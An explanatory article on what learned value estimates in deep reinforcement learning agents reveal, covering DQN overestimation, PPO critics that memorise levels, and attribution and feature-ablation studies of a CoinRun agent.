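# What learned value functions in deep reinforcement learning agents reveal about anticipated reward

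## Reward, return and value in a game-playing agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards that mark how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the behaviour, and usually the same network or a second one also forecasts how much reward is still to come. This forecast approximates the value function. It is a number available at every moment of play, so researchers can record, analyse and test it. Video games suit this work because researchers can replay a situation at will and know exactly what earns a point. Saying that an agent "expects" or "anticipates" reward refers to this number, without implying that the agent feels or desires anything.

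### The agent and its games

At every step the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole field in terms of this loop. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, conventionally written π. The policy usually gives a probability for each available action, and the agent draws one action according to those probabilities. The loop repeats until the episode ends, when the player dies, finishes the level or runs out of time.

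Formally, a state includes everything that affects what happens next, but a game screen shows only part of it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) noted that many different internal states of an Atari game look the same on the screen, and they gave their network the last four frames instead of one. Missing information limits any forecast, because a network without memory has to output the same number for two situations that look identical, however different their futures are.

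Studies in this literature often use one of three families of games. The oldest is Atari 2600 console games, such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a common interface to hundreds of them. The agent receives the screen image as input, and its reward is the change in the game's score.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a randomly generated level and must get past saws, moving enemies and chasms to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

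*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) then introduced the Procgen suite, a set of 16 games with random levels, of which CoinRun was the first. In Maze, the agent has to find one piece of cheese, while in Miner it gets a small reward for each diamond and a larger one for the exit. The Procgen version of CoinRun leaves out the velocity markings that the earlier release painted onto the screen, so a single frame no longer shows how fast the character is moving.

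*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presents Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new random world, where a player with 17 possible actions must eat, drink, sleep and fight, and progress from collecting wood to making the iron pickaxe needed to mine a diamond. The player earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

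### From reward to return

Reward belongs to one step. What an agent trains to increase is the return, the sum of all later rewards, each discounted by how far off it is:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far ahead the forecast reaches. With γ at 0.999, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, and with γ at 0.99 it keeps about 37%. At 500 steps the two figures are 61% and less than 1%. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 for CoinRun because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a Crafter agent with γ at 0.99, and half of its episodes lasted longer than about 630 steps. At the start of such an episode, a diamond that the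 agent will dig up near the end adds almost nothing to the return, even if the agent is certain to get it.

A forecast return of 3 means three units of whatever reward the agent trained on, which may not be three points of the game's score. Mnih and colleagues wanted one set of training settings to work for games with very different scores, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. In the Procgen experiments, the researchers normalised the rewards during training. The coin in CoinRun is worth 10 in the version that *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, but it is often easier to count it as 1.

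### A value belongs to a policy

Nobody knows the return in advance, since it depends on chance and on what the agent does next. The value function is its average. The state-value function V gives the average return from a state s, and the action-value function Q gives the average return after taking a particular action a in that state:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

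E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that could happen. The difference between the two functions is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the agent is in a good position worth 0.86 and the action under consideration is a jump straight into a saw, then Q is 0 and the advantage is −0.86.

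The value of a state is easy to calculate in CoinRun because the coin is the only reward. If the coin gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.999, reaching it in 100 steps yields a return of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If the agent, playing as it usually does, has a 95% chance of reaching the coin in 100 steps and otherwise gets nothing, the value of the state is about 0.95 × 0.905 = 0.86. This is the average of the returns from successful and failed episodes, 0.905 and 0, weighted by how often each occurs, so no single episode yields 0.86. The chance of success and the number of steps can't be recovered from the value alone, because a state from which the agent is certain to reach the coin in 150 steps also has a value of about 0.86.

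The π in the definitions means that V predicts the return the agent will get if it keeps following its current policy. Most misreadings of value estimates come from overlooking this. For a clumsier agent that dies half the time before it reaches the coin, the correct value of the same CoinRun screen drops from 0.86 to about 0.45. A low value can therefore mean that the level is hard or that the agent plays badly, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers also define an optimal value function, the highest return that any policy could achieve from a state, but few agents play well enough for their own value function to match it.

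Because training changes the policy, it also changes the value the network should predict. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, describes the case where the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end and there is no discounting. The correct value is then the probability that the current policy's continuations succeed, so it changes each time the policy does. In a game-playing agent, the network's estimate likewise always lags slightly behind the current policy.

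A policy and an environment together determine the value function. A trained network approximates this function, and the number it outputs, called the value estimate, can be wrong.

### Learning a forecast from a later forecast

The obvious way to train such a network is to let the agent finish an episode, add up the discounted rewards, and adjust the network to bring its earlier outputs closer to the total. Arulkumaran and colleagues call this the Monte Carlo approach. It requires no assumptions about how the game works, but the network can't be adjusted until the episode ends. The totals are also noisy, because one unlucky jump at step 90 changes the totals for all 89 steps before it.

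The alternative relies on a property of value functions called the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes after it:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. (The value after the end of an episode is zero, since no further reward can arrive. That is why the value of a doomed state in CoinRun falls even though the game has no penalty for dying.) If a network's estimates satisfied this equation everywhere, they would be correct. Where they do not, the gap shows how to correct them. The gap on one actual step is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

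δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error, δ, is the reward just received plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate. Training raises the old estimate when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. Using a later estimate as the target for an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

The CoinRun state in the earlier example was worth 0.86. If the agent moves one step closer to the coin, as forecast, and its chance of success is unchanged, the coin is now 99 steps away and the new estimate is very slightly higher. Discounting cancels this increase, so δ is zero. If an enemy instead comes into view and the chance of success drops to 60%, the new estimate is about 0.54, and δ is 0 + 0.999 × 0.54 − 0.86, or roughly −0.32. No reward has arrived or been lost at this point, so the whole error comes from the change in the forecast. This makes TD errors useful for detecting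 when an agent's expectations shift.

Bootstrapping can go wrong because the later forecast may be inaccurate. An error near the coin then spreads backwards to earlier states as training goes on. Mnih and colleagues also point out that the targets depend on the network's own weights, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the correct answers are fixed before training starts. They handled this by computing the targets with an older copy of the weights, held fixed while the new ones changed. Many algorithms bootstrap only partly, using actual rewards for a number of steps and a forecast for the rest.

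### DQN acts on its estimates, PPO learns from them

What an estimate has to do with behaviour depends on the algorithm, and two of them cover most of the agents in question.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the system that Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari. Its network takes in the screen and outputs one number per available action, its estimate of Q for that action. There is no separate policy. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except that in training it also picks a random action some of the time (at first always, and after the first million frames one time in ten) so that it keeps trying new things. The target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state,

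r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

with the maximum running over the next actions a′. Taking the maximum means that the network learns about the policy which always picks the best-looking action, even though the agent that gathers the experience sometimes acts at random. In their first tests this method beat earlier learning algorithms on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of Atari games.

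DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so changing an estimate changes the agent's behaviour only if it changes which action ranks highest. Adding 5 to every action's estimate would leave its play unchanged but make its forecast of the return badly off. Good play is therefore rather weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which divides the work between an actor and a critic. The actor outputs the policy, a probability for each action, and the critic outputs an estimate of V. In each round of training, the agent plays for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm uses the critic to compute an advantage for every action the agent took. It then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than forecast and lowers the probability of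 those that turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability by more than about 20% (in the usual setting) from its value when the agent gathered the data. The algorithm also trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the returns computed from the same stretch of play.

The advantages usually come from generalized advantage estimation, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced. The method adds up the current and later TD errors with shrinking weights: Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At 0, only the immediate TD error counts. At 1, the critic's later forecasts cancel out and the estimate depends on the actual rewards instead. The Procgen agents used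 0.95, and the Crafter agent of Naderi and colleagues used 0.8.

So the critic matters a great deal in training. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports that, in a phone-operating agent, an untrained critic gives such poor advantage estimates that the actor makes large, harmful changes early on. The actor is therefore kept frozen until the critic has caught up. The critic is discarded after training, and the finished agent doesn't need it, since the actor alone supplies the probabilities from which the agent draws its actions. A researcher who finds that a PPO critic's estimate jumps when a coin appears has learned something about the forecast, but still has to show that the actor responds to the coin too. The actor and critic are often not fully separate, though. PPO allows them to share most of one network and differ only in their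 final outputs, in which case training the critic also shapes the features on which the actions depend.

### Three ways of examining an estimate

Researchers mostly study these estimates with three tools. Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or internal activations, for example to estimate how much of a CoinRun value estimate comes from the saw ahead and how much from the coin behind it. A counterfactual test changes one element of a state, holds the rest fixed and records how the value estimate changes. In Crafter, for example, Naderi and colleagues remove the iron pickaxe from the inventory of an agent standing in front of a diamond. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the distance to a goal, from another network's internal activations.

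## How well the estimate matches the reward that follows

The simplest way to study a value estimate is to plot it while the agent plays. Mnih and colleagues did this for 30 frames of Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and fires torpedoes at enemies. The estimate jumps after an enemy appears on the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and falls back to roughly its original level once the enemy is gone.

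This curve's shape follows from the definition of a value function. Before the enemy appears, the estimate already includes the rewards the agent usually collects from whatever appears later. The enemy adds one more reward, which becomes more certain as the torpedo approaches. When the torpedo hits, the agent receives this reward and the estimate falls, because a value counts only rewards still to come. The fall doesn't mean that anything went wrong, and in the TD error the reward just received offsets it.

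The curve is good evidence that a network trained only on screen images and scores can produce a forecast that follows events in the game, but it is weak evidence for anything more. Mnih and colleagues picked the segment, and they didn't compare the estimates with the rewards the agent went on to collect. The curve would have the same shape if every estimate were three times too high. The plot also can't separate the effect of the enemy from the effects of other changes on the screen during those frames.

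They also tracked the estimates throughout training. Before training, they collected a fixed set of states by playing at random. They then regularly averaged the network's highest action value in each of these states. This average rose smoothly in all seven games while the agent's score was very noisy, and they suggested it as a more stable measure of progress. But the average also rises if the estimates become inflated and the agent gets no better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) later reported two Atari games in which the estimates rose while the scores fell.

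### Playing on from the same state

Researchers can check an estimate directly by saving the game in some state, letting the agent play on from there many times, and averaging the discounted returns from these continuations, called rollouts. With enough rollouts, the average approaches the state's true value under the agent's policy, and the difference between that average and the network's output is the estimate's error.

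In the CoinRun state worth 0.86, every episode returns either 0.905 or nothing, so after a single rollout even a perfect estimate seems to be wrong by about 0.05 or 0.86. The returns have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average of 100 rollouts is typically off by 0.02, and halving that error takes 400 rollouts. Checking thousands of states this way takes a lot of computation. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training agents together with a network that evaluates them, used extensive rollouts of this kind as the ground truth and reported the average size of the errors.

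The rollouts also have to match what the network learned to predict. If a researcher makes a PPO agent always take its most probable action instead of sampling, the returns come from a different policy. The discount factor and reward scale must also match those used in training. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that on Atari, where training usually clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the discounted returns are often much smaller than the game's scores. Comparing estimates with raw scores would therefore hide overestimation.

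A researcher can also run the check with less computation by letting the agent play normally and comparing the estimate for each state it visits with the return that followed on that one occasion. Each comparison is noisy, but much of the noise cancels out over many episodes. The result describes the average over all these states, so large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

In two-player games simple enough for a computer to solve exactly, learned estimates can be checked without rollouts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares learned estimates with the output of perfect solvers. But a solver gives the value under perfect play, so an agent that plays badly could predict its own results correctly and still do poorly on this test.

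### Bias, calibration and ranking

Value estimates can be wrong in several ways, and which errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. Bias is the average difference between the estimates and the true values. Estimates are calibrated if states with an estimate of, say, 0.7 have an average return of 0.7. They rank states correctly if states with higher true values get higher estimates.

Suppose four equally common CoinRun states have true values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Three hypothetical critics might estimate these values as follows.

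| Critic | Estimates | Bias | Average size of error | Calibrated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high everywhere | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | +0.3 | 0.3 | No | Correct |
| Same number everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes | None |
| Differences too small | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 | No | Correct |

The critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere has the largest errors, and its estimate of 1.1 is impossible in a game where the only reward is one coin worth 1. But it gets every difference between states right, so if its estimate drops by 0.2 when a saw comes into view, the true value has also dropped by 0.2. The critic that outputs 0.5 everywhere is unbiased and calibrated, since 0.5 is the correct average, but its output gives no information about any particular state.

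Researchers mostly read curves like the one from Seaquest for their rises and falls, which a constant bias doesn't affect. To say how much reward the agent expects, though, they need an unbiased and calibrated estimate. An agent that acts on its estimates, like DQN, only needs to rank the best action first. For this reason, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* measures decisions separately from values, by calculating how much the agent loses when it takes its preferred action instead of the best one.

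### Why Q-learning estimates run high

DQN's training target is biased upward because it includes the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose there are ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects whichever estimate the noise raised most. The average would be about 0.56 with two actions and about 1.82 with the 18 actions of the full Atari set.

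The noise doesn't have to be normal, or even random. van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the bias appears under much weaker conditions. They take a state with m actions, all of the same true value, and assume that the errors in the estimates add up to zero without all being zero. If C is the mean squared error, then the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1)).

For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third. If errors sum to zero and some are negative, at least one must be positive, and taking the maximum picks it out. They also built an example without noise. Ten actions had identical true values, and for each action they fitted a polynomial to exact samples of these values, leaving out different samples for different actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the truth almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through all of its samples, was less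 accurate between them. Neural networks are also very flexible, so they may have the same problem.

Bootstrapping then passes the inflation back to earlier states, where it builds up. In an idealised case where the maximum adds 0.01 in every state and γ is 0.99, the estimates end up 0.99 too high, which is 99 times the original error, because the inflation b has to satisfy b = 0.99 × (b + 0.01). In practice the inflation differs between states and actions, so it can also distort their ranking.

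An older method called double Q-learning avoids the problem by keeping two sets of estimates. One of them picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. In the example with ten worthless actions, the action that looks best in the first set has an average value of 0 in the second, provided that the errors in the two sets are independent. van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this for DQN, which already keeps an older copy of its network for computing targets. In their version, Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy evaluates it:

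r + γ Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_current(s′, a).

### Estimated and actual returns on Atari

To measure the bias in real games, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN for 200 million frames per game, and repeated the training with six random seeds for six of the games. At regular intervals they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged its value estimates. After training, they ran the best policies for several episodes and averaged the discounted returns the agents obtained from each state they visited. The two averages should agree if the network is unbiased.

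DQN's value estimates consistently ended up far above the actual returns, while Double DQN's came much closer. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the gap was so extreme that the researchers had to plot the estimates on a logarithmic scale. DQN's scores in both games dropped as the overestimation began. The researchers found that DQN overestimated returns in all 49 games they tested, by varying amounts.

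"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" plots the gaps between estimate and return as curves, while its tables give scores. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the mean rose from 241.1% to 330.3%. In Asterix, the score rose from 70% to 180%. When episodes began at positions taken from a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Because the two algorithms differed only in their target in these comparisons, the results are strong evidence that overestimation was harming DQN's play overall.

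More accurate value estimates don't go with higher scores in every game. DQN played Pong optimally although it slightly overestimated its returns, and in Centipede the switch to Double DQN reduced the score from 63% to 21%. A change in score therefore can't replace a direct measurement of accuracy.

More recently, Nagarajan and colleagues trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games, five times each, and subtracted the average return from the average estimate over all completed test episodes. Double DQN had been invented a decade earlier to remedy overestimation, but it still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no reward. The researchers attribute this to the older copy of the network, which is only a delayed version of the current one. The two therefore share many errors, and the copy often overestimates the same actions that the current network does.

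Their own algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the original idea. It trains two Q-functions on different samples of the agent's experience, and each evaluates the action the other picks. In the standard version, the two Q-functions share all of the network except its final layer. This version reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised an aggregate measure of the scores by 31% over Double DQN. Using two entirely separate networks reduced overestimation much further, often turning it into underestimation, but raised the aggregate score by a smaller 23%. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates still more and made the agent play considerably worse.

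The newer results strengthen the case against taking DQN-type estimates at face value. When such a network predicts a reward of 8, the reward that follows is probably lower, by an amount that depends on the game, the architecture and the training data. These results don't show whether the network ranks individual states correctly, because an average over whole episodes measures only bias.

### Critics that fit their targets and miss the returns

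PPO's critic doesn't take a maximum over actions and learns from states the agent visited, so it lacks this source of bias, though it isn't necessarily accurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the critics of PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated robotics tasks, in which the agent has to make a jointed figure walk or hop. The paper's numbers don't transfer directly to video games, but they are still useful because the training method is the same.

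They measured how far each critic's estimates were from the returns and from the target used in training, which is the critic's previous estimate plus the estimated advantage. Both errors were small on data from the agent's training. On fresh data, the critic still matched the kind of target it had been trained on, but its estimates differed from the true value by about 50%.

A likely reason is that the target includes the critic's own previous estimate, so a new critic that differs little from the old one will be close to the target even if both are far from the returns. The 50% figure may also include some noise if each return came from a single run. Even so, a low value loss at the end of training is poor evidence that a critic predicts returns well, because it mostly shows that the critic's estimates are close to targets computed partly from its own earlier estimates.

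An inaccurate critic can still be very useful in training, as when PPO uses its estimates as a baseline for evaluating the actor's actions. Ilyas and colleagues compared the critic with no baseline and with a much better baseline, which they fitted to the returns from five million steps of the current policy. The better baseline made the policy updates far less noisy, but the critic reduced the noise only a little when the agent used the usual 2,000 or so steps per update. Yet agents trained without any baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward as those trained with the critic. An agent's success in training with a critic therefore doesn't prove that the critic's estimates are accurate.

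### Forecasts that depend on recognising the level

In games with many levels, a critic can also be accurate for a reason unrelated to the situation on the screen. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal somewhere to its right. They chose two levels whose openings have the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform and differ only in colours and background patterns. The correct action in both openings is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so the first opening has the higher value.

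A PPO agent trained on 200 game levels gave a higher value estimate to one of those levels than to another, longer one, although nothing in the visible layout showed how long either was. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that its network had memorised features of individual levels, such as the black background of one and the blue background of the other. The background doesn't affect how the game unfolds and only helps the network recognise which level it is in.

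If γ is 0.999, as in the CoinRun experiments, length alone has little effect on the value. An agent certain to reach the goal would have a value of 9.76 at the start of the shorter level and 9.51 at the start of the longer one. Differences in danger probably matter more. On Ninja's training levels, PPO scored 7.3 out of 10 on average, so it failed about a quarter of the time. A critic that recognises a level could have memorised how often the agent dies there as well as how long the level takes.

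To support their explanation, Raileanu and Fergus also plotted the estimate over a whole episode in single levels of Ninja, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper. Since the only reward in the Ninja level comes at the end, the true value rises almost in a straight line as the agent approaches the goal. The estimates of the PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose in nearly the same way, as if the network encoded the number of remaining steps, but those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Like the Seaquest curve, these plots are individual examples, although here the researchers could compare the estimates with the true value.

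A broader test used the first screens of 200 levels in Ninja, Climber and Jumper. All the agents had trained on these levels, but some had trained on thousands of others too. In general, the more levels an agent had trained on, the less its estimates varied across the 200 opening screens. This would be expected if memorising becomes harder as the number of levels grows, because the network would then have to predict an average over all the levels that begin in a similar way. On opening screens, such a network resembles the critic in the table that outputs 0.5 everywhere. It can't tell good levels from bad ones, but its forecast may be well calibrated for a level it has never seen.

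They also took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels, made ten versions of each screen with different backgrounds, and measured how much the networks' outputs changed. PPO's value estimates generally changed more than the advantages predicted by their own alternative agent. This comparison is only suggestive, because values in these games tend to be larger than advantages anyway.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels but also had a higher value loss, whereas in a single fixed environment one would normally expect better agents to have a lower loss. The same memorising explains this result. With 10,000 levels, the value function has far more to learn in the same amount of training, and much of what would reduce its loss is specific to one level. The loss is calculated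 from returns on the training levels, so it doesn't measure how accurate the estimates would be on other levels.

Memorising in the critic affects how the agent plays because PPO's actor and critic often share most of their network. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the critic its own network and trained the actor's network to predict advantages instead of values. An advantage depends much less on how far away the goal is, so the advantage of standing still is about the same in the two Ninja openings. Averaged over all 16 Procgen games, this agent scored 62% higher than PPO on new levels and 31% higher on training levels. A variant whose actor network predicted values generalised less well. The separate critic still produced the nearly straight line over the course of an episode, so it had presumably memorised the levels as before, but its memorised features no longer shaped the actor's.

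*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this separation in Procgen-style training. It finds that actors and critics with separate networks systematically extract different information, and that actors benefit from information common to all levels. It also finds that some additional training objectives make the critic's predictions more accurate but can keep the agent from reaching the best policy, because the critic influences which experience the agent collects.

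The number of training levels matters as much as the size of the error when judging a critic's estimates. If a critic has seen only 200 levels, its estimates can closely match rollout returns on those levels even if they depend on the background. The check has to include levels from outside the training set, and the policy has to play them too, since the agent may perform worse there, which would lower the true values. In Ninja, for instance, PPO's average score fell from 7.3 on the training levels to 5.9 on new ones. A critic that kept its old forecasts would overestimate by about 1.4 points before discounting, even though its training target contains no maximum over actions.

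## Which objects on the screen raise or lower the estimate

A critic that outputs 0.86 for a CoinRun screen may be responding to the saw ahead, the coin at the edge of the screen, or only a familiar background colour. The number alone doesn't show which, so researchers use attribution to find out.

In 2020, a group of interpretability researchers studied in unusual detail how objects on the screen affect the value estimate of a PPO agent they had trained on CoinRun. They used the original version of the game, which has velocity markings in the top left corner. Their network has no memory. It passes a single 64 × 64 pixel image through five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then through three fully connected layers. The last layer outputs the value estimate and the probabilities of the nine actions, so the actor and critic share everything before it. After about two billion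 steps of training, the agent failed fewer than one level in a hundred. Its value estimate is roughly the probability of reaching the coin, and the researchers give it as a percentage.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

The researchers divided the estimate among the activations of the third convolutional layer, because that was where they could recognise objects. This means treating the network as two functions, one after the other:

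V(x) = F(A(x))

The function A turns the screen x into the layer's activations, and the function F turns those activations into the value estimate. The activations form a grid over the screen, with 32 numbers at each position, one per channel. Each channel responds to a different pattern.

A simple way to attribute the estimate to activations is to multiply each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the estimate changes when that activation changes slightly. This fails when an activation has already had its full effect. Suppose the estimate F depends on a single activation a, with F(a) = 0.6 + 0.3 × min(a, 1), and a is 2. The estimate is 0.9, and without the activation it would be 0.6. But changing a slightly from 2 has no effect on the estimate, so the gradient is zero and the activation gets no credit.

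Integrated gradients avoids this by scaling all the activations up from zero to their actual values and averaging the gradient along the way:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ∇F lists the gradient for each activation, α runs from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its own average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 0.3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.15, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 0.3. The researchers approximated the integral by computing the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

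The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0). When α increases by a tiny amount dα, each activation aᵢ grows by aᵢdα, and F changes by the sum of these increases, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up the changes in F from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(A(x)) − F(0), which equals V(x) − F(0). Integrated gradients adds up the same changes separately for each activation.

F(0) is the baseline, the estimate that the rest of the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. The researchers chose it because it was of the same order as the agent's average value estimate. It isn't the value of an empty level, and perhaps no screen could produce it. An attribution of +2% to a coin is therefore relative to a layer with zero activations, and removing the coin from the screen might change the estimate by a different amount.

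The straight path from zero is also a choice. Suppose that F includes the product of two activations, a × b, because an enemy matters only when the character is on the ground. The straight path gives half of this term to each activation. A path that raised a first and b second would give all of it to b, with the same total. The exact sum is useful, but it doesn't make the straight path's division the only reasonable one.

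### From channels to coins, saws and enemies

Integrated gradients returns thousands of numbers for every screen. To reduce them to a few readable features, the researchers sampled a few thousand screens from the agent's play and computed the attributions for each. They arranged the results in a table with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each of the 32 channels. Then they applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. The first gives how strongly each feature appears in each row, and the second defines each feature as a weighted combination of channels. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers first split them into positive and negative parts and entered these as separate rows.

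To find out what each feature detects, the researchers collected the patches of screen where it responded most strongly. With four features, the patches showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Each feature was close to a single channel of the network. The researchers also tried generating images that would activate the channels, which works well on image classifiers, but got only clouds of colour. Factorizing the activations also gave meaningful features, but with so few features, factorizing the attributions gave more relevant ones, because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the estimate.

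The researchers then coloured each screen by feature, showing positive and negative attributions separately. Coins usually raised the estimate, while saws and enemies lowered it. In one example screen, the ten largest combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The feature names are only approximate, because one coin feature also responded to the white marking that appears in the top left corner when the character is running right at full speed.

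### False detections

The researchers looked for forecast errors at steps with an unusually high or low advantage estimate. At one such step, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% and immediately fell back. According to the attributions, the network had responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape, which happened to be next to a wall, as if it were a coin.

In another case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, again for a single step. The network responded to the agent's own character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, as if it were a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the character caused most of the drop. Neither error lasted long enough to affect how the agent played.

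Nothing relevant happened in the game at these two moments, but someone looking only at the value curve would have had to guess that. The estimate follows what the network detects, which is usually but not always what is there. The explanation of the second error is less certain than that of the first, because most features in that frame had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a good part of the total attribution lay outside all the features. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but noted that the factorization weights every frame equally, so a few strange frames have little influence on which features it finds.

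"Understanding RL Vision" also examines several hand-picked lost levels step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and by the time the saw reappeared, the character had moved too far right to avoid it. A network without memory can't account for a hidden saw, so its value estimate stays high until the saw comes back into view. In another level, the platform on which the agent was about to land dropped out of view. In a third, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box onto an enemy. Bad luck in sampling actions often contributed as well.

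### Why an attribution can have the wrong sign

The signs of some attributions made no obvious sense. On one screen, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution in one position and a negative one right next to it. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because some things nearly always appear together.

In one example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, and the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. One network could add 1% for each object, while another could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both produce the same estimate on every screen that shows the two objects together, so training does little to favor one network over the other. In the second network, the wall has a negative attribution even though walls are no threat to the agent.

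A negative attribution to an object is weak evidence that the network has learned to associate the object with failure, because other parts of the calculation may compensate for it. If the coin appeared without the wall, the first network would add 1% to its estimate and the second would add 3%. Researchers have since moved the coin away from the end of the level to find out what CoinRun agents pursue.

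### Cutting a feature out of the network

To test whether the features were what they seemed, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a particular feature. If v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any set of activations that points along v and leaves the rest alone. (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) They built P into the weights of the next layer. As each feature was close to a single channel, this came close to disconnecting that channel. They made one agent blind to buzzsaws in this way and another blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had hit whenever it failed.

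| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail at buzzsaws about 34 times as often, with no increase in failures at enemies. This suggests that the agent relied on the feature, since removing it should otherwise have made little difference. Removing the feature for enemies moving left had a slightly less specific effect, because failures at enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so an agent that ignores one moving left may hit it after it turns.

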